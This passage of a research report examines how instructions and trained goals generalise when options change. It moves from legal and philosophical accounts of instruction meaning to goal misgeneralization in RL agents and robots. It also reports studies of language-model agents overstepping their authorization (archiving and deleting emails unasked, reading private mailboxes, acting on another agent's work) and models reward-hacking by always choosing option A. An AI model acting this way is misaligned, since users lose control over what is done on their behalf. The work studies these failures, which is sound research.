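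The main difficulty is that people seldom state exceptions. A parent who sends a child upstairs for fifteen minutes doesn't want the child to stay there if a bear comes in through the window, and it would be odd to insist that the instruction means the child should. A defender of literal meaning might say that it gives way when it is obviously unsuitable, but Greenawalt sees no principled way to say how obvious that has to be. Flanagan's *Revisiting the Contribution of Literal Meaning to Legal Meaning* (2010) goes further, with a formal argument that literal meaning can never decide what is legally correct. It builds on the debate over H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park.

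Word meanings may well stay fixed when the options change. On this view, the child with the bear has to work out what to do from something other than the meaning of the instruction.

### Options nobody considered

In a short remark beside §70 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes one person telling another to show some children a game. The second person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the first person must have thought of the dice game and excluded it when giving the order.

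He doesn't answer, but he evidently expects the reader to say no. A dice game is certainly a game, but the objection is fair even if the speaker never thought of dice. So an order can fail to cover something that fits its words, even if nobody consciously excluded it. One explanation is that the order never covered options the speaker hadn't considered.

The surrounding sections give this some support. Wittgenstein argues that people use the word "game" perfectly well even though nobody has drawn a boundary around it, and that anyone can draw one for a special purpose. In §80 he imagines a chair that disappears when someone goes to fetch it, then reappears, then disappears again. People have no rules for whether to call such a thing a chair, and they don't miss having them. An instruction might likewise work in ordinary cases without settling what to do in strange ones.

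Taken strictly, though, the considered-options view excludes too much. Suppose the helper teaches the children hopscotch, and the speaker had never thought of hopscotch either. The helper has clearly done what the speaker asked. If the speaker had no particular game in mind, the strict version would leave the helper with nothing to teach. Wittgenstein's question counts against this version as much as against a literal reading, because it suggests that what the speaker was thinking doesn't settle what the order covers.

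On a looser version, an instruction covers options similar enough to the ones the speaker had in mind. Wittgenstein thinks people explain the word "game" in much the same way, by describing a few games and adding that similar things are games too. But hopscotch and dice both differ from hide-and-seek in many ways. The helper has to know that gambling is the difference that matters, and can't work that out from similarity alone.

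One of Greenawalt's examples suits the considered-options view better. A team is three points ahead with 24 seconds left, and the coach says, "Don't shoot; run out the clock." A player then finds herself unguarded under the basket, with a shot she almost never misses. If someone had asked the coach beforehand about very easy shots, the coach might have forbidden them, allowed them, or said, "I wasn't thinking of those", and then decided. In the last case the coach would be making a new decision, not revealing an earlier one, and the considered-options view describes this correctly. But the player has about a second to choose, and learning that the instruction left the matter open doesn't help her. Greenawalt would also hesitate to call an instruction open when it leans one way on balance.

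### Whatever serves the purpose

The purpose view explains the example of the children's games more easily. If the speaker wanted the children to have some harmless fun, the order covers hopscotch and excludes gambling, whether or not the speaker thought of either. The purpose view also explains why the housekeeper can buy soup meat from a similar shop nearby after Store X burns down. Greenawalt considers this as faithful to the instruction as the housekeeper can be.

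Most instructions, however, have several purposes, some broader than others, which can lead to different actions. The player under the basket should probably shoot if the basketball coach's purpose was to win, but she shouldn't if it was to keep the ball away from the other team for as long as possible. When a purpose is very broad, a person can serve it by acting just as they would have without the instruction. In a later part of the housekeeper's story, the city rations food, and the housekeeper stops buying meat and spends the family's allowance on other things. This still serves the employer's general aim of feeding the children well. But the housekeeper would have bought the same food without any order about soup meat, so Greenawalt thinks it clearer to say that the order has lost its force than that the housekeeper is still carrying it out.

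The view can also take too much choice away from the person who gave the instruction. Suppose the employer would choose Store Y as the replacement because she thinks a pleasant store is likely to sell good meat, but the housekeeper knows that the meat is better at Store Z. On this view, if the purpose is good meat, the housekeeper should go to Z, although the employer would have picked Y. Greenawalt thinks the answer depends on how specific the employer has been, how confident the housekeeper is, how much the difference matters, and whom they both regard as the expert. Greenawalt recalls a summer job looking after clay tennis courts for a professional, in which both understood that the helper's opinion counted for very little. An assistant may know far more than the traveller about fares but much less about how the traveller feels after a night in an airport, so it would be an expert on only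 part of the decision.

### What agency law lets an agent infer

Courts have faced these problems because people often act for others they can't reach. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains rules from an influential summary of US agency law. It defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the *principal*, under the principal's control. Software isn't a person in this sense, but the rules show how lawyers have weighed an instruction's wording against its purpose.

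Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reproduces §2.02, which lets an agent do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". An agent who has to drive a package across the country can buy fuel at the principal's expense, but not a games console. A draft article by the international body UNIDROIT puts the purpose view more broadly, letting an agent do whatever the situation requires to fulfil the aims behind the grant of authority.

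The US rule distinguishes more carefully between when the principal gives an instruction and when the agent acts on it. The rule relies on the agent's reasonable understanding of the principal's words and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent should read the words as a reasonable person would in light of any circumstances the agent has notice of. But the agent must infer the objectives from what the principal has communicated and from the circumstances that created the agency. In this report's terms, the agent works out the purpose from the situation in which the principal gave the instruction, then applies it to the options at execution.

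Under a separate rule, a change in circumstances ends an agent's authority if the agent should reasonably conclude from it that the principal "no longer would assent", according to the American Law Institute. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example in which an agent is told to buy silver and the price then doubles overnight. The agent may reasonably infer that the order no longer stands, or is at least on hold.

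This rule can stop the agent from buying silver, but it doesn't authorize buying copper instead. For that, the agent would have to show that copper was necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, or rely on some other source of authority. One such source is an emergency. As Core2Learn's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* explains, an agent who faces unforeseen circumstances and can't practicably reach the principal may take steps that would normally need permission. Without an emergency, it is easier for an agent to justify stopping than to justify a substitute. That seems right for many software assistants too, since a traveller can usually book a flight that the assistant left unbooked, but may not be able to get a refund on the wrong one. (A fare that is about to sell out is an exception.)

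Agency law only partly supports the purpose view. Agents also have a duty to follow all lawful instructions, so a good purpose doesn't entitle them to ignore a clear order. And the law is mostly about who is bound and who has to pay. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes a rule that an agent is liable only for conduct contrary to the principal's wishes as the agent had reason to understand them at the time. An agent who reasonably misreads a principal can therefore owe nothing, so the absence of liability doesn't show what the instruction covered.

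### Where the views give different verdicts

The table applies the three views to cases from this section and to the traveller who hates connections. It uses the looser version of the considered-options view and assumes that nobody had thought about the new option.

| Case | Fixed meaning | Considered options | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying meat elsewhere after Store X burns down | Not covered | Left open | Covered |
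| Teaching the children to gamble with dice | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the aim was only to keep them busy |
| Booking the morning flight that now has two stops | Covered | Left open | Not covered |
| Buying silver after the price doubles | Covered | Left open | Depends on why the principal wants silver |

People who hold different views about what an instruction covers can still recommend the same action. Someone who holds the fixed-meaning view can agree that the housekeeper should go to another shop, but will call it a justified departure from the order. The difference matters afterwards, because the housekeeper ought to mention a departure from the order but may have nothing to report if going to the other shop counts as carrying it out.

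In the two-stop flight example, the choice of view can change which flight the assistant books. An assistant that follows the fixed meaning will book the two-stop flight. One that thinks the instruction left the matter open will ask, and one that follows the purpose will book the afternoon nonstop. The nonstop is best for this traveller, but the assistant can't tell from the earlier instruction whether the traveller wants to avoid connections or prefers early flights. So the purpose view is hardest to apply when two features that used to come together no longer do. When there is time to ask, the considered-options view is the safest to follow.

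Greenawalt suggests it may be better not to settle on a single sense of "meaning", and that anyone who theorises about an instruction's meaning should say which sense they are using. This seems sensible, because whether the words fit an option and whether the helper is entitled to choose it are separate questions, and a helper often needs to answer both.

In a problem from the Restatement, which Open Casebook sets for students, a new option fits the words of an instruction but not its known meaning. A photographer authorizes a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager understands that this doesn't include making other agreements on the photographer's behalf. A magazine then sends a cheque with a line printed on the back saying that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. Signing it would still be "endorsing a cheque", but it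 would also settle any dispute between the photographer and the magazine, which the manager knows is beyond the job. Under the rule that a known meaning comes first, the manager seems to have no authority to give up those claims and should ring the photographer before signing.

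## Trained systems that learned from too few options

Unlike the photographer's manager, who had an instruction to interpret, many AI systems learn what to do from rewards or examples. The situations in their training determine what they learn to aim for, much as the available options determine what a phrase refers to. If two goals require the same action in every training situation, the system earns the same reward whichever one it pursues.

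*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every training distribution. A system trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere, though the definition doesn't specify how likely that is.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with flights. A traveller, Alice, scores flights by subtracting 5 points for each stop, 3 for flying at night and 1 for each unit of cost. Her assistant looks for weights that reproduce two of her past bookings, each chosen from a list of flights. It happens to find weights that also subtract 5 for each stop, but add 2 for a night flight and 1 for each unit of cost. The table shows scores for the flights in both lists and in a new list added here for illustration.

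| List | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Night, nonstop, cost 7 (booked) | −10 | 9 |
| First | Night, one stop, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| First | Day, one stop, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Night, nonstop, cost 8 (booked) | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Night, one stop, cost 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Day, one stop, cost 7 | −12 | 2 |
| New | Day, nonstop, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
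| New | Night, nonstop, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

The assistant's weights fit both bookings perfectly, yet on the new list it picks the expensive night flight. If Alice had been offered a second nonstop when she made those bookings, her choice would have shown what else she cared about. A human helper would probably have avoided the mistake by expecting Alice to dislike paying more, as most people do. The assistant lacked that expectation and used weights that fit her bookings.

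### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of the problem in neural networks trained by reward. Its best-known case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses to illustrate the problem, comes from a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, with enemies and obstacles in the way. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

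In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the right end, so the agent never had to choose between getting the coin and going right. This ambiguity came from the levels, whereas the ambiguity in an instruction comes from its wording. "The morning flight" is a poor description of what someone who hates connections wants, and a better description would have helped. CoinRun's reward already described exactly what the designers wanted and would have given the right score for a coin in any position. The agent also had no speaker to reason about, whereas a person who hears "get the coin" will pick it up wherever it is.

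Some of the agent's successes were probably accidents, since a coin may lie in its path. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

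"The end of the level" was ambiguous too. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, so it was apparently heading right rather than towards the wall. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values at the wall, so one training run had produced two different proxies.

The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to prepare the agent for coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed anywhere within larger and larger areas around that corner. The mouse relied on location until the area was quite large, so a little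 variety in training isn't always enough.

### Other missing options

The first two cases in the table come from Langosco and colleagues and the rest from Shah and colleagues.

| Training | Missing option | What the system did when it met that option |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes with one goal, a yellow diagonal line | A choice between a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
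| Mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and a reward for each chest opened | More keys than chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| 25-step games with apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields to pick up | A board with no monsters left | Went on collecting shields and got fewer apples |
| Chopping trees for reward, starting with no skill | Being good at chopping when few trees remain | Usually cut down the whole forest |
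| Visiting places in the right order, with a partner that knows the order | A partner that goes the wrong way | Followed the partner and scored worse than a random policy |
| Ten worked sums, each with two unknowns | A sum with no unknowns | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" |

These cases differ from instructions in different ways. The yellow line counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training shows which they wanted. The case resembles that of the basketball coach who hadn't thought about easy shots, except that nobody was there to make a new decision.

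The training did contain evidence against the proxy, because neither the keys nor the shields ever earned a reward. Someone who hears a single instruction has no such evidence. A system can learn the wrong goal even when pursuing the right one earns slightly more reward.

The monster and tree agents changed their own options. After about 25 steps the monster agent had often destroyed every monster, a situation its short training games almost never included. Agents trained on 100-step games handled it well. An assistant can likewise create situations its user never considered. Unlike most assistants, though, the tree agent kept receiving rewards as it learned, and after a long barren period it began to chop sustainably. It recovered only because the trees could grow back. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, they died out for good.

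The agent with the misleading partner also received its rewards as an input, so at every step it had a signal that it was going wrong. A traveller's assistant would usually get no such signal until the traveller complained.

The sums come closest to an ordinary instruction because they involve a language model, the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and a written prompt. Gopher handled one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still output a request for a value before answering. The prompt covered this case, stating that the computer "provides the value of the expression when the values of all variables are known". The wording was therefore adequate, but the examples had more influence, which is the reverse of the flight problem.

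Shah and colleagues are less sure about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They suspect its training included few harmful questions, so "be informative" would have worked as well in training as "be informative unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told the people rating the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the model learned what its training rewarded. The researchers also note that they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

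### Which goal wins a tie

When training can't separate two goals, something other than the reward has to decide between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified system that chooses at random among several fixed policies. Policy $i$ has a score $\eta_i$, its probability $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and it earns an average training reward $r_i$. If training follows the gradient of the average reward $\bar r$, each score changes at the rate

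$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Suppose "go right" starts with a probability of 50%, "get the coin" with 30% and a useless policy with 20%. The first two earn 1 and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8, and the first two each exceed it by 0.2. The score of "go right" then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and that of "get the coin" at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability of the useless policy falls towards zero, but the gap between "go right" and "get the coin" also widens, although both earn the same reward. Real networks don't hold a fixed stock of policies, so this only illustrates how a small initial bias can grow.

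Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such biases in real networks. They trained 108 agents in mazes containing a single goal object, such as a red cross, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The agents had never had to choose between objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Using one score per object for each agent, the researchers correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Consistent choices are therefore poor evidence that a system has learned the goal its designers meant.

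Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, but the agent that preferred the yellow gem had chosen by colour. That agent faced only one gem and one line, so its choice is weak evidence about colour and shape in general. Brown and Young also trained most of their agents on a second goal after the first. Preferences from the first stage persisted, and if the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued what was new in the second goal less. A developer who looks only at the last round of training may therefore miss that earlier rounds lacked some options.

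### Searching for the levels that matter

If a few well-chosen levels can teach the right goal, one remedy is to search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines which levels to look for. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a set amount $C$ short of the best possible result on the true goal. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels met in use are distinguishing, and all the remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case has $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1. These shares measure the separation of features described in the previous section over a whole population of situations.

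Ordinary training maximizes the average score. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of levels, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner may score 0 in the other 1% of levels, but its average can still be within 0.01 of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average can produce a policy that pursues the proxy wherever it is deployed.

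They propose to minimize regret instead, meaning the gap between a policy's result $V$ on a level $\theta$ and the best possible result there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary picks the levels where the current policy $\pi$ has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner has low regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps picking levels with the cheese elsewhere. A perfect policy that can see the whole level would have no regret on any level. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level the adversary could have picked, however rare it was in training.

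The researchers compared random sampling of levels with two regret-based methods in three maze games. One method stores the levels with the most regret and reuses them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. With random sampling, about 10% of levels had to be distinguishing for the agent to learn the right goal in two of the games, and 1% in the third. With cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The strongest version of ACCEL still succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

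That version had an unrealistic advantage, because a separate program solved every level to calculate the regret exactly. A practical system has to estimate the best possible result from the best one it has seen. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate was often too low, since agents rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce. Using these estimates, ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

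Minimax regret also can't use a level that the adversary can't reach. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL couldn't increase the share of distinguishing levels when it was exactly zero. A variant whose edits could create such levels succeeded even then. The approach also requires a correct reward on levels that designers may never have thought about. A program can score cheese in any position, but a traveller who has never considered two-stop flights may have to decide what they think of them before those flights can be scored.

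### The right answer was always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of the coin experiment for language models. They turned school maths problems into questions with four options, and used 1,266 of them to train ten models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. In one set of training runs, the right answer was always option A, so the models never saw a question whose right answer was B, C or D. In the other set, its position varied. Every reward was correct in both sets.

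Many of the models learned to choose A. On 135 new questions with the answers shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right after ordinary training. After always-A training, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly didn't learn to choose A, but size alone didn't predict which models would.

Some models still worked out the right number but then chose A. A judge model found this in 66% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 6% after ordinary training. A cruder check of only the last number in the reasoning gave 19% and 0%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both methods show a large increase, so the models could still do at least some of the maths. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, and the first stage of training required only the letter, which may have made the shortcut easier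 to learn.

The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. On one test question with a harmful choice and an honest one, it picked the harmful choice in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. Further training with shuffled answers removed the habit in some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

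Barzdukas and colleagues built models designed to fail outside their training. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as either Alice or Bob. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. At first the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with rewards on A-labelled questions only, and it came to play Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model had never learned a character that answered everything, so the reward could only make it favour one of the two narrow ones.

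In another version the labels were years. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on them, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. The researchers say the construction is artificial and don't expect it to look much like natural failures. It shows that a model can do well in training and still refuse completely elsewhere, but not that ordinary training would ever produce such a model.

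### Robots that can do without the command

Unlike the game-playing agents above, robots that follow language receive a command in words every time, but they can still learn to ignore it. A robot that has only seen one task done in each scene can learn to choose the task from the scene alone.

*APT* (2026) puts a limit on what such a robot loses. Let $a$ be the demonstrated action, $v$ the camera view and $\ell$ the command, and let $H$ measure uncertainty:

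$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The middle part is how much the command helps predict the action. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the command that remains once the robot has seen the scene. If 99% of the demonstrations in a scene follow one command and 1% another, that uncertainty is 0.056, compared with 0.69 for an even split. So a robot that ignores the command does at most 0.056 worse on its training measure. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derived the same limit a few months earlier. Both papers add that training will drift towards ignoring the command because that is simpler. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the inequality.

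In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the commands given to three robot policies that take images and text. They used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Policy | With commands | Without commands | Without commands, in the part where ten tasks share one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
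| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |

The results in the last column are consistent with the robot having used the scene, rather than the command, to choose its task. A robot that always did the same one of ten tasks would score 10%.

The researchers then gave the robots new but feasible commands in familiar scenes. On average, π0.5 followed the command in 13.2% of trials and did the task it had practised in that scene in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. In one group of tasks, they also removed the object used in the practised task. The average success rate doubled from 20% to 40%, although the commands stayed the same and never mentioned that object. Sen's dinner guest also responds to options nobody chose, but does so out of politeness, whereas the robots were only distracted by the object.

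*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews two other results that fit this explanation. In the part of LIBERO where ten tasks share a scene, Xie and Alanwar gave OpenVLA-OFT the command for a different task, and it did that task in 97% of trials. In another part, where the robot has to pick up a named object, Jiang and colleagues changed the name, and four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Robots seem to learn to use commands where the training scene leaves several tasks open.

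Even then, a robot may treat the command as a label for a memorized movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes this from ignoring the command. A robot with this habit will do any of its ten tasks on request, but may reach for the object's old position if someone moves it.

The problem does not show up in some tests. In one *ManipScope* (2026) scene, the target is always the red block, so a robot with a fixed preference for red passes. *ManipScope* also includes a separate test that changes the requested target. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built entirely on this principle. Every scene offers at least two things the robot could sensibly do, and only one of them fits the command. The main check of language use kept 100 scenes fixed, each with six kinds of object, and changed only the instruction given to π0.5.

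| Instruction | Reached the named object | Reached any object | Lifted any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | | |
| Names a different object in the scene | 72% | | |
| Just says "object" | | 100% | 66% |
| Empty | | 100% | 64% |
| Names an object that isn't there | | 99% | 66% |

The robot found the newly named object almost as often as the original one, so it was clearly using the words. The same base model mostly ignored new commands in the study by Fang and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues had trained it on scenes with several candidates. However, the robots, tasks and measures also differed, so the comparison isn't controlled. All of these trials took place in simulation, and the training covered the same families of tasks as the test.

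The last three rows show that even these scenes lacked the option of doing nothing. Jang and colleagues point out that robot demonstrations begin with a command and end when the task is done, and that some developers delete the moments when the arm is still. They gave six policies an empty command, and all six started moving in every trial. Five of them completed a task nobody had asked for, in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. When the command described something impossible, two versions of a policy called GR00T also completed some task in 61% to 73% of trials.

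Putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the command stopped none of the six robots. The researchers then retrained one of the GR00T policies, replacing 15% of its commands with blanks, vague sentences or random letters and making holding still the correct response to them. The policy never again completed a task on such input, but in two of three training runs its arm didn't reliably stay in place. It also still started to move when the command named a missing object or an impossible action.

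## Language-model agents that can do more than the instruction envisaged

The robots that moved without a command had never learned that they could do nothing. Agents built on language models usually understand the task and finish it, but they may also do things they weren't asked to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. The deleted emails were only promotions, so Emily has lost nothing she wanted, but she hadn't authorized the agent to delete anything.

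The agent needed access to the inbox to make its suggestions, and the same access let it delete messages. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, describes this gap with two sets. Let $P$ be the actions that the system permits and $D$ the smaller set that the instructions assign. An agent exceeds its scope when it changes something through an action $a$ that is in the first set but not the second:

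$$a \in P \setminus D$$

Organisations can't easily close the gap by shrinking $P$. As Kanchi points out, they grant permissions to roles, which change slowly, but assign work by task, which can change every hour. A change in the available options can also widen the gap. For example, if Emily connects her calendar to the agent, $P$ grows but $D$ doesn't.

Access rules specify $P$ exactly, but people rarely write down $D$, so researchers who want to measure overstepping have to decide for each task what the instruction authorized.

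### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and expanded them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, a description of what would complete it, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorize. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but hasn't authorized it to post there from the user's account. Nothing in the test environment blocks the unauthorized action, and the agent can finish without it. The tasks also put some pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction, an urgent-looking item beside the relevant one, or a shortcut that saves several steps.

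The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning made no overall difference. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

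Agents completed 92% of the tasks, and 1,209 of the 6,327 completed runs included an overstep. A test of task completion alone would have passed all 1,209, and a test for harm alone would have missed many of them. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action did direct harm, agents took the action 17.9% of the time when it was directly harmful and 20.8% of the time when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

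Zhang and colleagues' figures are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often an agent will exceed its authorization in ordinary use. The researchers built the tasks from cases in which agents had overstepped, and 118 of the 286 contain material planted to mislead the agent. On the other hand, they looked only for the actions they had specified in advance, so they may have missed other unauthorized actions. Their results therefore don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them.

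It can also be unclear whether an agent has done more than it was asked. A human checked 100 of a language model's judgments about overstepping and disagreed with three. In one of those three cases, the user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. It sent the dates along with the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought this went beyond "dates", while the language model judging the case treated the extra details as context.

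Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates with tasks designed to be tempting. Their Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks in seven areas. An agent can do each task within bounds with some effort, but each also offers a useful shortcut outside them. The bounds cover the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the objective it may pursue and how long it may carry on. For example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it is also able to search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for more material.

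The researchers tested 13 models. The table shows six of them, with the percentage of runs in which each completed the task, overstepped, or completed the task without overstepping.

| Model | Completed | Overstepped | Completed without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5 | 60.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5 | 23.6 | 62.7 |
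| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7 | 16.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.1 |

The models that finished the most tasks also overstepped the most. Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model, did best in the last column. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping, most likely because nearly all their combinations completed over 80% of the tasks. Cao and colleagues included models like Llama-4-Maverick, which seldom overstepped partly because it got little done. Making one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, plan first had a similar effect. Its rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but it completed only 23% of the tasks in which it stayed within bounds, down from 94%.

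The five Qwen models all completed between 90% and 93% of their tasks but overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, so the ability to finish a task can't fully explain how often a model oversteps. The most common overstep in every model was reading data that the task didn't call for. Agents usually did this in the first half of a run, and tended to enlarge the task or continue past its end in the second half.

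### Whether the task required it

An agent might overstep because it has no other way to do what the user asked. To check for this, Cao and colleagues pooled the runs of eight models and looked for runs that completed a task without any overstep. They found at least one for 86% of the tasks they analysed. Most of the tasks could therefore be done within bounds, though the result doesn't show that any one model could have done them all that way.

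In a smaller check, a person examined 20 of the tasks and found that only 70% could be completed without overstepping. Some of the recorded oversteps may therefore have been hard to avoid.

The researchers also kept a task only if an agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, which guaranteed that the final set would be tempting. They call the benchmark a stress test and don't present its rates as estimates of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

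Most of these oversteps would have looked helpful. An agent that searches a manager's mailbox to improve an email arguably serves the purpose of the request, but the search isn't necessary for writing the email (roughly the test that agency law applies), and few users would expect it. The purpose view of instructions gives such an agent too much freedom unless the purpose includes what the user would want left alone.

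Neither benchmark was designed to study option change. In Cao and colleagues' tasks, the agent typically comes across the tempting option in the output of a legitimate step, so it learns of an option that the user never mentioned. But no task has a second version without that option, so the effect of finding it can't be separated from the model's general habits.

AuthorizationBench comes a little closer. Its 14 kinds of pressure include an old instruction that still seems to apply although its context has changed, and software that no longer works as documented. Zhang and colleagues don't report rates for each kind, but they do report results for 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted instructions to mislead them. An agent's surroundings can evidently change how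 well it keeps to its scope even when nobody is trying to trick it, but these pairs changed the pressure on the agent rather than its options.

### The same tools, listed and unlisted

Kanchi's experiment kept the task, the tools and the permissions the same, and varied whether the agent saw one of its options in a list. Two copies of the same model each had to get a software release ready by a deadline, using a shared pool of machines. A written record assigned one release to each copy. Both could technically act on either release, and simulations showed that a perfect player could finish on time without touching the other copy's release.

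The experiment varied three things. The list of possible actions shown to the agent either included one on the other agent's release or didn't. The agent either learned what that action would achieve or didn't. And its reward depended either on its own score alone or on a comparison of the two scores. With the comparison, an agent with score $S_i$ received

$$R_i = 50 + \frac{S_i - S_j}{2}$$

where $S_j$ is the other agent's score. An agent heading for a score of 0 while the other is heading for 100 will receive nothing. If it makes the other agent fail too, it receives 50. The table shows how many of 52 runs in each condition included an action on the other agent's release.

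| Reward | Other agent's release in the list | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | Not listed (four conditions) | 0 in each | 0 in each | 0 in each |
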